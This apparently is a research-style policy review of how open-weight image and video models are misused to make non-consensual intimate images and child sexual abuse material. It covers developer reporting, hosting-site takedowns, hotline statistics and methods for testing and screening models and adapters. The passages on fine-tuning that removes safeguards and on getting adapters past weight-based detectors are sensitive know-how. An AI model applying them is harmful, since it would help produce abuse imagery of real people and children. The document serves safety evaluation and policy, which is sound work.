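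Alibaba was one of the developers in their wider survey of video models, published in December 2025. The survey covered ten families of general-purpose video models, found by searching Hugging Face for models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. It checked the technical reports for any mention of four kinds of safeguard, and the licences for any mention of NCII. In the table, "brief" means less than a paragraph and "longer" means a paragraph or more.

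| Model | Data filtering | Safeguards added after training | Misuse tests | Staged release | NCII in licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | brief | none | none | none | none |
| Stable Video Diffusion | none | none | none | none | longer |
| HunyuanVideo | none | none | none | none | brief |
| LTX-Video | none | none | none | none | none |
| SeedVR2 | none | none | none | none | none |
| CogVideoX | brief | none | brief | none | none |
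| AnimateDiff-Lightning | none | none | none | none | longer |
| Stable Virtual Camera | none | none | none | none | longer |
| Cosmos | brief | longer | none | none | brief |
| Mochi 1 | brief | none | none | none | none |

Developers wrote more about NCII in their licences, which take little effort to write and are hard to enforce, than in their accounts of testing. Of the ten reports, only CogVideoX's mentioned tests for sexual content, and none mentioned tests after fine-tuning. The CogVideoX team was also the only one to reply to Kamachee and colleagues. It said it had done some filtering and testing but didn't say how much.

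The survey measured what developers reported, so it may understate what they did. Stability AI says it stress-tested every model between April 2024 and April 2025, yet the technical report for Stable Virtual Camera, a model it released in that period, mentions no such tests. Kamachee and colleagues also read only English-language reports, although some developers are based in countries where English is not the official language. The survey covered video models, so it doesn't measure how common testing is among developers of image models. The survey is still strong evidence that developers don't follow a shared reporting standard, so a customer or hosting site trying to choose the safer of two video models would usually have no reported test results to compare.

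### What hosting sites remove

Under Thorn's standard, hosting sites should also assess other people's models before accepting them. A site that cannot do that should at least make uploaders describe their child-safety measures, and use the answers to decide whether to accept the model. As of April 2025, Civitai did neither, according to Portnoff and Simpson. The company said it lacked automated tools for assessing models and did not have enough hardware to test them at full scale.

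Civitai relied mainly on removing models after someone reported them. Since joining Thorn's scheme in 2024, it had taken down 282 models that could produce CSAM and put 15 of them back after adding safeguards. It had also blocked 380 attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM. It finds these by comparing new uploads with a list of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the files it has removed. This takes little computing power and reliably catches exact copies, but it misses copies that have been even slightly changed, because their hashes are different. It also misses new abusive models that nobody has reported.

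For its largest clean-up, Civitai said in *Policy Update* (22 May 2025) that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, even if the content was entirely innocent. It said it had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new AI regulations in the United States and Europe. The site had promised a year earlier to follow Thorn's principles, but those concern children. It acted on adults' likenesses when the law was changing and its income was at risk.

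Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* calls such companies the "ultimate arbiter" of what is easily available online. In practice, they already act as gatekeepers for these sites. They can act quickly and across borders, but they are concerned with commercial risk and have little reason to protect lawful uses such as political satire, which Civitai's ban also covered.

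Users began copying the banned models before Civitai deleted them. They uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many had uninformative names such as "Test model", and a separate website identified the files for users. Two of the models depicted Vladimir Putin and could have been used for satire, but the vast majority depicted female celebrities.

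Researchers at the University of Zurich had counted at least 50,000 deleted models, so the copies that 404 Media found were at most a tenth of them. The ban may have made most of these models harder to get, at least for casual users. The share still available could be higher than a tenth, because people were still uploading copies and may have put others elsewhere.

Hugging Face's rules were narrower than Civitai's. In 2025 they prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent, but did not expressly prohibit models of real people. An adapter that reproduces an actor's face is not itself sexual content, so a moderator could decide that it broke no rule until someone misused it. Some models on the site clearly broke the rules because their makers had designed them to produce nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities, in some cases from pictures taken when the person was a child. Kamachee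 and colleagues report that some of these models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Hugging Face could have found many of the copies with existing technology. The Zurich researchers had a list of the deleted models' hashes, and comparing a site's files with that list would have detected any exact copy. Thorn's standard already recommends this check for models built to make CSAM. Sites would have to agree on what belongs on a shared list of models banned over NCII, and Civitai and Hugging Face had different rules.

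A developer's licence can also affect what a large site offers. From 31 July 2025 Stability AI prohibited the use of its models to generate sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would withdraw the company's core models from its image generator to comply. Stability AI could identify Civitai and hold it to the licence, but could do little about someone running an old copy of a model at home.

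### Screening adapters from their weights

Hosting sites receive too many adapters to test by hand, and testing one for CSAM by generating images may be illegal. In July 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published a detection method that doesn't generate any images (Africa, Heine and colleagues, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*). They first examined 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting site to see how much their descriptions revealed. Only 21% came with detailed training records, which uploaders can falsify or omit, so the researchers looked for evidence in the adapters' weights.

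A LoRA adapter adds a matrix ΔW = BA to a layer of the base model. If the adapter has learned one subject, this matrix has roughly the form

ΔW = γwaᵀ

For an input *x* to a layer, the adapter adds γ(aᵀx)w to the layer's output. The vector *a* is the input pattern that activates the adapter, such as one produced by a particular word in the prompt. The vector *w* is the direction of the change, and the number *γ* sets its strength. Changing *a* gives the adapter a new trigger word, and changing *γ* can make the effect stronger, but *w* still encodes the subject.

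Real adapters are less tidy, so Africa and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find u₁, the output direction in which each ΔW acts most strongly. They join the u₁ from each relevant layer into one list, which has 12,480 numbers for the older model Stable Diffusion 1.5. A simple classifier then learns which lists go with which subjects, without running the image model or using a graphics card.

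The researchers trained 300 adapters on harmless, computer-generated faces of apparent adults, youths or children, using age as a substitute for abusive content instead of training abusive adapters. The classifier distinguished the three groups with an average score of 0.993. This score is the probability that it ranks an adapter from the right group above one from another group, so 0.5 would be guesswork. When the researchers hid the subject behind a secret trigger word, the score for adapters trained on children's faces was still 0.96.

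False alarms also seem to be rare. The classifier made no confident mistakes on 627 harmless adapters of unrelated subjects, such as birds and landscapes, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. For the 446,000 adapters that Civitai's users trained in 2024, that would mean up to roughly 2,100 false alarms, which a moderation team could investigate over a year.

But the classifier only recognises children, so it cannot tell an abusive adapter from a lawful one that someone might train on drawings of a child to illustrate a picture book. Africa and colleagues did not test it on any sexual content, including adapters that combine such content with children. It also does not help with NCII of adults, because an adapter of an actor's face looks the same whether its maker wants satire or pornography.

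Determined abusers could also get some adapters past the classifier. When the researchers mixed pictures of adults and children, it leaned towards "child" only once children made up about 55% of the training pictures. Two other evasion methods, whose details the researchers withheld, worked moderately well. Each base model also needs its own classifier. Each test adapter had just one subject, whereas people often train adapters on several subjects or combine adapters. Africa and colleagues propose using the method alongside existing moderation checks. A hosting site could reasonably use it to decide which uploads to examine first, but would need other evidence before removing them.

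## How much abuse depends on open-weight models

Developers' safeguards and hosting sites' clean-ups can only reduce abuse that depends on models people download. Abusers also use photo-editing software and hosted AI services, and nobody has measured how much of the abuse comes from each. Researchers have instead counted models, search results and reports to child-protection hotlines. These counts and the history of Stable Diffusion are strong evidence that open-weight models added a lot of abuse after 2022, but they are much less useful for estimating how much the next model would add.

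### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, assess the marginal risk of open models, compared with closed ones or older technology, in six steps adapted from computer security. For NCII, their answers were:

| Step | Answer for NCII |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures |
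| Existing risk without open models | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and a single bot on the messaging app Telegram made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Existing defences | Social media sites can take images down, but the software runs on home computers |
| Evidence of added risk | People have made vast numbers of images with open models, which they can fine-tune on one person and then share with users who have no expertise |
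| Ease of defending against it | Stopping the spread of general image models is mostly unfeasible, but acting against models tailored for NCII is feasible |
| Uncertainty | People will keep misusing the models already released, even if later ones have strong safeguards |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for NCII, but they found a low marginal risk when they applied the same steps to automated searches for software flaws. They also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that only one, a 2023 study of CSAM by researchers at Stanford and Thorn, had completed every step.

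The answer to the third step is more worrying for CSAM than for NCII. Companies find much of this material by comparing files with hashes of known abuse images. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child exploitation in the United States, shares more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A newly generated picture is not on the list, so hash matching misses it until someone has found and reviewed it. According to NTIA, synthetic CSAM was mostly unrealistic before AI image generators, for example in the style of Japanese animation. Realistic fakes also make it harder for investigators to identify children who are being abused now, a harm that counting pictures doesn't measure.

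A model released today competes with Stable Diffusion, FLUX and thousands of adapters, whereas in early 2022 the alternatives were photo editors and crude face-swapping programs. But Tse and colleagues reported in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with existing tools. They add that even a good comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users may fine-tune the model later.

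### The release of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI ran a beta test before it released Stable Diffusion 1.0. Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that the test covered NCII or that the company had red-teamed the model for sexual content. The model's training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset collected from the web that contained a lot of pornography and some CSAM.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022, became the most notorious version. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* lists the organizations involved. Runway released the model, building on its earlier work with a research group in Munich. Stability AI supplied the computing power. The non-profit LAION curated the training pictures, with funding from Hugging Face and Stability AI. A law requiring "the developer" to submit this model for review would have needed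 to define which of these organizations counted as the developer.

Thorn and Stanford researchers reported in June 2023 that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make CSAM. That December, Stanford researchers found CSAM in the model's training data. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. By September 2024, nearly two years after its release, the model had disappeared from Hugging Face, probably because Runway removed it, but other sites still offered it.

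When Thorn wrote its case study, versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography were still the most popular way to generate CSAM in dark-web communities devoted to child abuse. Thorn considers the model unusually dangerous because its training data included CSAM and combined adult sexual images with ordinary pictures of children. But photorealistic AI images made up about 1% of the CSAM files that members of the sampled communities shared. That share had hardly changed since June 2023, although the AI images had become more realistic.

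Thorn thinks that cleaner training data and other good practices by the original developers would have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists had adopted them too. This is a notable concession from a charity that campaigns for such safeguards, but it is a judgement about what might have happened, not a measurement. Abusers largely passed over the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0, but they could still use version 1.5, so their choice doesn't show what they would have done without version 1.5.

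### Models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues measured the supply of models rather than images. Civitai let uploaders label their models, and the tag "Celebrity" almost always meant that a model produced realistic pictures of an identifiable person. The researchers collected the records of every model with this tag, 34,439 in all, of which four-fifths were LoRA adapters. Users had downloaded these models 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 downloads each.

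Many of the people depicted in models with the celebrity tag were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,100 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. The makers of some of the most popular models used around 200 pictures of the person, but 20 are enough, and many private individuals have that many online.

A small group of users uploaded much of the supply. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded at least one of these models, one had uploaded 975, and about half had uploaded only one. Banning the busiest uploaders might therefore reduce the supply faster than reviewing base models would, at least until they opened new accounts.

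The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these were designed to depict real people, and 96% of those depicted women. The proportion was much higher for the newer model family:

| Model family | Variants examined | Variants depicting real people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) |
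| FLUX | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) |

Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released the first FLUX models, and reached almost 2,400 in December. This is some of the best evidence that a new open-weight model can add to the problem even when older ones are freely available. It isn't proof, because the researchers couldn't tell how many of the celebrity models people would have made from Stable Diffusion without FLUX.

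The count also doesn't measure how many of the models people used to make NCII. Only 77 had the tag "nude" and 46 the tag "nsfw", a label for sexual or otherwise explicit content. About 5,000 had the tag "sexy". Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any pictures with the models. Someone who downloads a model may never use it, or may make thousands of pictures with it.

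### Which video models people use for sexual content

Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which open-weight video models people prefer for sexual content. They searched for the names of the ten model families in their survey on six Reddit forums, three of them for sexual content, as well as on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. For each family they calculated its share of the sexual results and its share of the other results, then divided the first by the second. A ratio above 1 means that a family is more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere. The four families that they singled out had these ratios:

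| Model family | Mentions on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Wan 2.x, from Alibaba, accounted for a larger share of sexual content than of other content in every comparison. It made up 40% of the sexual results on Reddit and 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai. The difference on Civitai was small only because Wan also made up 91% of the other videos there.

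The results for the other families are much less reliable. LTX-Video's ratio ranges from 0.04 to 2.33 depending on the site and what the researchers counted. A search result may be a question or complaint about a model, and short names such as "Wan" and "Cosmos" can match unrelated posts. Kamachee and colleagues had to assume that a model popular for sexual content in general is popular for NCII, because searching for NCII itself would have raised legal and ethical problems.

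The study supports the claim that abuse is concentrated in a few model families, so reviewing a few developers could cover much of it. But its percentages cover only open-weight models, so they can't show how much abuse would remain if nobody had published such models.

### What the hotlines count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Most of the alarm has been about the videos, which increased from 13 to 3,443, a rise of 26,385% that is so large because the 2024 count was tiny. Subtracting the videos from the totals leaves about 7,000 still images in 2024 and 4,586 in 2025, a fall of roughly a third. Offenders did not necessarily make fewer pictures, since the IWF can count only what its analysts find.

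AI material is still a small part of IWF's caseload. The charity received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193 the year before, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). IWF's *Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports in total, so roughly one in 630 contained AI material, though one report can include many images. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that the same child may appear repeatedly, so image counts don't show how many victims there are.

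In the first half of 2026, the IWF received 420 reports from under-18s who believed someone had faked sexual images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to its *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The reports include images made with ordinary photo editing and images that did not meet the legal definition of CSAM. Children have been able to mark an image as fake only since 2025, so some of the growth may reflect greater awareness of the option.

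NCMEC's figures are far larger and easier to misread. Its reporting line received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the last figure as follows:

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon's AI division with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
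| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and written prompts to try to generate CSAM | over 30,000 |
| Users putting a CSAM file into an AI system without written prompts | over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | over 133,000 |

For six months, newspapers and politicians treated Amazon's reports to NCMEC as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. In January 2026, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, explained the confusion. NCMEC's form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons. Amazon, which was scanning the data it used to train AI models, ticked it 380,000 times in the first half of 2025, but none of those reports concerned AI-generated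 material. Amazon also said it had set its scanner to be over-inclusive, so many of the files were probably not CSAM.

The remaining reports, about 182,000, involve people who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material. That is still a serious number, but it probably reflects hosted services more than open-weight models. Companies file more than 99% of reports to NCMEC, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home is reported only if they later share the pictures or get caught. A rise in NCMEC's figures could therefore be the result of hosted services getting better at detecting abuse.

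NCMEC's own staff provide a more direct measure. They labelled over 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while the companies that submitted files flagged only about 11,000. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom investigators identified as direct victims in 2024 and 2025.

Neither organisation's figures show which models people used. Mai and colleagues explain that people who share such images rarely say how they made them, and that fine-tuning may remove a watermark. NTIA stated in 2024 that open models generated most NCII and CSAM but gave no percentage. Thorn's findings from offenders' forums make the claim plausible, but no public dataset can confirm it or show whether it is still true.

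### The Grok episode

The best evidence that abuse does not require open weights comes from xAI's Grok, whose users began making sexualised images of real people with its image editor in late December 2025. One researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026, according to an NBC News report that Kamachee and colleagues cite. Not all of these would meet the definition of NCII, because a sexualised image need not be nude or intimate. But people were clearly using a closed model for mass abuse, and a review limited to open-weight models would not have covered it. The fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 also came from a closed model.

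Kamachee and colleagues had examined Grok's video generator weeks earlier, in November 2025. Its ratio of 0.58 made it seem less of a problem than Wan, even though xAI had deliberately allowed it to make sexual videos. The editing feature that people misused in December was a different product, but the episode is a reason not to use search counts to predict where abuse will appear next.

Closed models are still less dangerous than open ones, because their owners have the means to prevent abuse. xAI failed to use those means properly with Grok, but DALL-E 2 was also closed and has no known abuse on the same scale. After a backlash, X, the social network on which Grok runs, limited some of the images, although NBC News reported that Grok would still make them. Regulators and the public could at least direct their demands at one company, whereas no one could restrict the use of Stable Diffusion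 1.5 in this way after its release.

The numbers are also hard to compare. Grok's users made many of their requests in public on X, so outsiders could count the results. Nobody can count the pictures that people make on their own computers, and there could be far fewer or far more of them than Grok produced. The episode does show that the baseline for marginal risk can shift quickly. While a popular hosted service edits photos to undress people on request, a new open-weight model adds little for a casual abuser, but it may add much more once that service tightens its rules.

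### Whether existing models make review pointless

Many opponents of review argue that the tools are already publicly available. Kapoor and colleagues accept this factual claim, and offenders' continued use of Stable Diffusion 1.5 supports it. If a model from 2022 still meets their needs, withholding another general image generator may make little difference to them.

The argument is weaker when a new model does something that older ones did badly. People who wanted realistic pictures of celebrities adopted FLUX within weeks, although they already had Stable Diffusion. The IWF found almost no realistic AI videos of child abuse in 2024 and thousands in 2025, when much better video models were available. Its data do not link those videos to open-weight models, so the timing is only suggestive. Still, *H*, the harm that new models would add without independent review, probably comes mostly from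 a few releases that bring a new ability or a large gain in realism.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that even partial obstacles help, citing research on online piracy in which removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Other research found that users moved toward legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower. Determined people could still find free copies, but many others didn't bother. Kamachee and colleagues expect a similar effect with NCII, especially because many of its creators are teenagers, who may act on impulse and give up easily.

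The comparison supports action by hosting sites more than review before release. Search engines in those studies hid copies that already existed, much as Civitai did when it deleted models of real people. Reviewing a new model doesn't make the old ones harder to find. Someone looking for a pirated film can also buy it legally, but someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate has no legal alternative and may try another tool. The 11% to 14% figure is also a rise in legal sales, not a measured fall in piracy.

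Teenagers also rarely use a base model directly. They use nudify apps, whose makers have the skill and a financial reason to get around a developer's safeguards. One maker who succeeds can serve thousands of customers, so the safeguards might have no effect on those customers. They would help only if they raised the app makers' costs enough to drive some out of business or make their products noticeably worse.

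Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early releases influence what people build later, because users write guides, adapters and software for the model they already have. This argument does not depend on piracy. The effects of an early mistake can last. LAION released the LAION-5B dataset in March 2022, and by the time the cleaned version appeared, developers had used the original to train models that remain popular. Reviewing the first capable model of a new kind could therefore prevent much more harm than reviewing the tenth.

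Such a review would have to select models by what they can do. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) points out that licensing rules for models trained with very large amounts of computing power would miss the models people use for NCII and CSAM, which need far less computing power to train. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has only 860 million parameters, fewer than a third as many as i1, Zeng and colleagues' research model.

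## Whether a test before release can predict later misuse

Choosing models for review by their capabilities requires measuring those capabilities before release. Testers usually prompt a model many times and count the abusive images it produces. This suits a hosted service, because customers will use the same model that the testers used. It understates the risk of an open-weight model, because abusers can retrain it. Testing for CSAM this way is also a crime in many countries.

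### Testing the outputs

Suppose testers try 4,000 prompts, roughly as many as Cinder used on FLUX.2, and get no abusive pictures. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 3 in 4,000, or 0.075%. A hosted service with that failure rate could suspend most abusers before they succeeded. Someone running the model at home can try 1,000 prompts overnight. With a failure rate of 0.075%, they would have about a 53% chance of getting at least one abusive picture, even without retraining the model.

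The result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, warn that testers' prompts may not resemble what offenders type, and that a fixed set of prompts soon goes out of date as offenders change their methods. There is no standard test dataset for CSAM, because hardly anyone may lawfully hold the material. The paper adds that safety scores may partly reflect a model's general ability, so a poor model could pass because it draws people badly.

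Retraining is a bigger problem. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can bring back harmful behaviour even when the user has an innocent purpose. Retrained models are also harder to test by their outputs. Such tests assume that the tester has a prompt that triggers the abusive content and a classifier that recognises it. According to *What Lurks Within?* (2025), these assumptions often fail for models that hobbyists have modified.

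### Testing under fine-tuning

A test under fine-tuning measures how much work it takes to restore an ability that the developer removed or suppressed. The tester picks an ability that is legal to test, such as drawing nude adults, and trains copies of the model on increasing numbers of example pictures. The tester then prompts each copy and records how often it produces the content. An abuser can choose whichever method works best, so the tester should try several and keep the highest result at each budget:

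F(b) = maxₐ Fₐ(b)

Here *b* is the budget, *a* is the method of attack, and Fₐ(b) is the share of prompts on which the model produces the blocked content after that attack. An ordinary output test measures only F(0), the result with no retraining. These invented figures for two models show why the rest of the curve is important:

| Training pictures | Model A produces blocked content | Model B produces blocked content |
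|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 20 | 70% | 6% |
| 200 | 90% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 80% |

Model A does better in the output test, but retraining it on 20 pictures is enough to undo most of its protection, while Model B takes closer to 2,000. A reviewer who reported only that both models had passed, with fewer than 5% failures, would leave out this more important difference. The reviewer could also draw the curve for a popular existing model. If the new model is no easier to retrain and its pictures are no more realistic, it probably adds little risk.

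Testers can measure the resources an attacker needs in pictures, computing time or working hours. A safeguard that withstands thousands of training steps may still be weak, since Casper and colleagues note that an attacker may complete those steps in minutes for tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether finding suitable training pictures would be a greater obstacle. For adult nudity it would hardly be an obstacle, because such pictures are common on the web. Skill is harder to measure, though a tester could time people with different levels of experience as they attempt the attack with ordinary software. These measurements show only what the first successful attacker needs, because later users can download the modified model.

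The outcome also depends heavily on who runs the test. Different settings or training pictures can change it, and a safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another. Studies of safeguards added after training, mostly in language models, often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other researchers attack such safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred training steps. One step can use many examples, so these figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason for a reviewer to run attacks independently of the developer.

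Few developers publish hostile fine-tuning tests, in which testers retrain a model to try to remove its safeguards. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's language model gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests before release. Without these tests, a developer can get a good score from superficial safeguards that a little retraining removes.

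### Legal limits on testing for CSAM

Testers can examine much of a model's ability to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) without making any, by asking it to undress a photographed adult who has agreed to take part. They have no equivalent way to test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), even a failed attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, whatever the person's intent. The constitutional protection for some purely synthetic images is little help to a tester, because it depends partly on whether an image is obscene. Mai and colleagues explain that obscenity depends on context and community standards, so it cannot be determined from the image alone. A tester would have to make the image before finding out whether it was legal.

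A fine-tuning test for CSAM would be harder still, because the tester would need abuse images to train on. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, points out that looking for models offenders have already trained may also put researchers at risk. In England and Wales, possessing an image generator built to make CSAM is itself an offence.

Developers therefore don't test their models fully. Runway, for example, tests its models before release "to the extent legally permissible", according to McDowell. The policy is sensible, but outsiders can't tell from it which abilities the company left untested.

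Section 111 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 is meant to remove this obstacle. It creates a "technology testing defence", under which the government can authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM or NCII. The government planned to approve AI developers and child-protection charities. In November 2026 Mai and colleagues reported that the government was still putting the scheme into practice, so testers cannot yet rely on it.

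Once the scheme works, approved testers could also evaluate legal substitutes for CSAM testing, such as Thorn's separate tests for adult sexual content and realistic children. They could compare a model's scores on those tests with how often it produces CSAM. If the two matched closely across many models, developers elsewhere could use the substitutes with much more confidence.

Mai and colleagues found that the United States has no equivalent defence in federal or state law. British authorisation would not protect an American company from prosecution at home, so a worldwide testing requirement would currently force some developers to break their own country's law.

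### Auditing a model without generating pictures

Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn developed a method, Gaussian probing, to test whether someone has trained a LoRA adapter on CSAM. It looks for signs of that training inside the model instead of in the pictures it generates.

An auditor attaches the adapter to its base model and feeds in random noise, without a prompt. As the network processes the noise, the auditor records the numbers in some of its internal layers, then averages them over many noise inputs and processing steps:

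Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ H(νⱼ, t)

Each νⱼ is one of *m* noise inputs, *T* is the number of processing steps, and *H* is the list of numbers recorded at step *t*. The average, Φ, summarises how the adapter has changed the model's behaviour. A simple classifier then learns to use Φ to sort adapters into harmless, pornographic and CSAM.

The auditor never turns the result into a picture. In WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Suriyakumar says the team never runs the model "all the way to the end". This may matter legally because, according to Mai and colleagues, the US Justice Department's guidance treats data that someone can convert into an abuse image as CSAM.

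The researchers first used adult pornography as a legal substitute. They trained 1,000 adapters on harmless pictures and 1,000 on pornography, and both Gaussian probing and a simpler classifier that reads the raw weights could tell them apart. But the simpler classifier relied partly on the size of the weight changes, which an uploader can disguise. Among about 1,000 adapters from Civitai, the pornographic ones tended to have larger changes. After the researchers rescaled the weights to a standard size, the simpler classifier's score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while the score for Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. Africa and colleagues' method should also withstand rescaling, because it uses only the direction of the weight changes.

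Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested Gaussian probing on real CSAM adapters. Organisations with legal authority kept the files, and the researchers never possessed them. The method caught every one. The last column below gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with each result at 95% confidence:

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Missed | Possible true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
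| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | up to 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | up to 8% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 74 | 0 | up to 4% |

These limits may not hold if the adapters in the test differ from those in circulation. Outsiders cannot check this, because the researchers withheld the files' sources to avoid helping abusers find them. WebWire's press release describes the method as 100% accurate at identifying CSAM adapters, but the researchers warn in the paper against expecting near-perfect detection in practice.

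The method also wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21% for FLUX.1 [dev]. The FLUX rate may be higher because limits on computing and security led the researchers to use only four noise inputs, compared with 512 for the other models. At that rate, a site screening the 446,000 adapters that Civitai's users trained in 2024 would wrongly flag about 18,800. Its moderators would need other evidence, such as the uploader's history, to check these. Some of the flagged pornographic adapters may have been trained on CSAM, but the researchers could not tell which.

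Gaussian probing tests whether a model was trained directly on abuse images. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not design it to catch abilities that appear only when someone combines several adapters or merges models. Rescaling was the only form of evasion they tried. They also had to choose which layers to record for each base model, so someone would have to make that choice again for a new model design.

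The main limitation of Gaussian probing for a review before release is that it audits adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether it could audit a base model. Auditors can compare an adapter with thousands of others built on the same model, but there are few base models, and hardly any are reliably labeled for whether they can produce CSAM. The method is therefore promising for hosting sites, but it doesn't yet give reviewers a way to approve a new image model.

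### OpenAI's classifier as a grading tool

Testers who are legally allowed to produce pictures still have to grade them, and repeated exposure to abuse images can traumatise people. A good automatic grader would reduce that exposure. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is CSAM and whether AI may have generated it. OpenAI built it with NCMEC's help and offers it free to organisations it has vetted. These organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

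The classifier seems to be a clear improvement on OpenAI's previous tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads while finding about the same number of abusive images. A flagged image would then be about twice as likely to show abuse. At fal, a company that hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. That rate is useful for deciding which images a person should review first, but it is too low for a tester to count every flag as a failure.

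Missed images are a more serious problem in a safety test, because they make the tested model look safer than it is. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black in OpenAI's evaluation, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. Suppose an image model produced CSAM in 10% of tests for every group. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate would be about 6% for Black children and 8.5% to 9% for the others. A reviewer who relied on the classifier could approve a model that was noticeably more dangerous for Black children than the results suggested.

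OpenAI published these rates, so a reviewer could roughly correct for them, at least if the generated pictures resembled those in OpenAI's evaluation. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the makers of other CSAM classifiers publish no comparable figures, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their tools are better or worse than OpenAI's.

The classifier does not solve the legal problem, since it needs an image to grade, and it does not detect NCII of adults.

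### What a reviewer could certify today

For adult content, a reviewer could certify how often a particular version of a model failed on a described set of prompts, including edits of photographs of consenting adults. The certificate could also state how many pictures and hours a team needed to restore the model's ability to draw nudity. A second team could repeat both tests to check the results.

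For CSAM, a reviewer would mostly have to certify the developer's precautions. The developer could show that it had checked its training data against lists of known abuse images, though Kale and colleagues caution that complete removal is hard to guarantee because detection tools are imperfect. The reviewer could also measure how well the model depicts adult nudity and realistic children. Low scores would be reassuring, but no reviewer could certify that a capable base model cannot produce CSAM or be trained to produce it.

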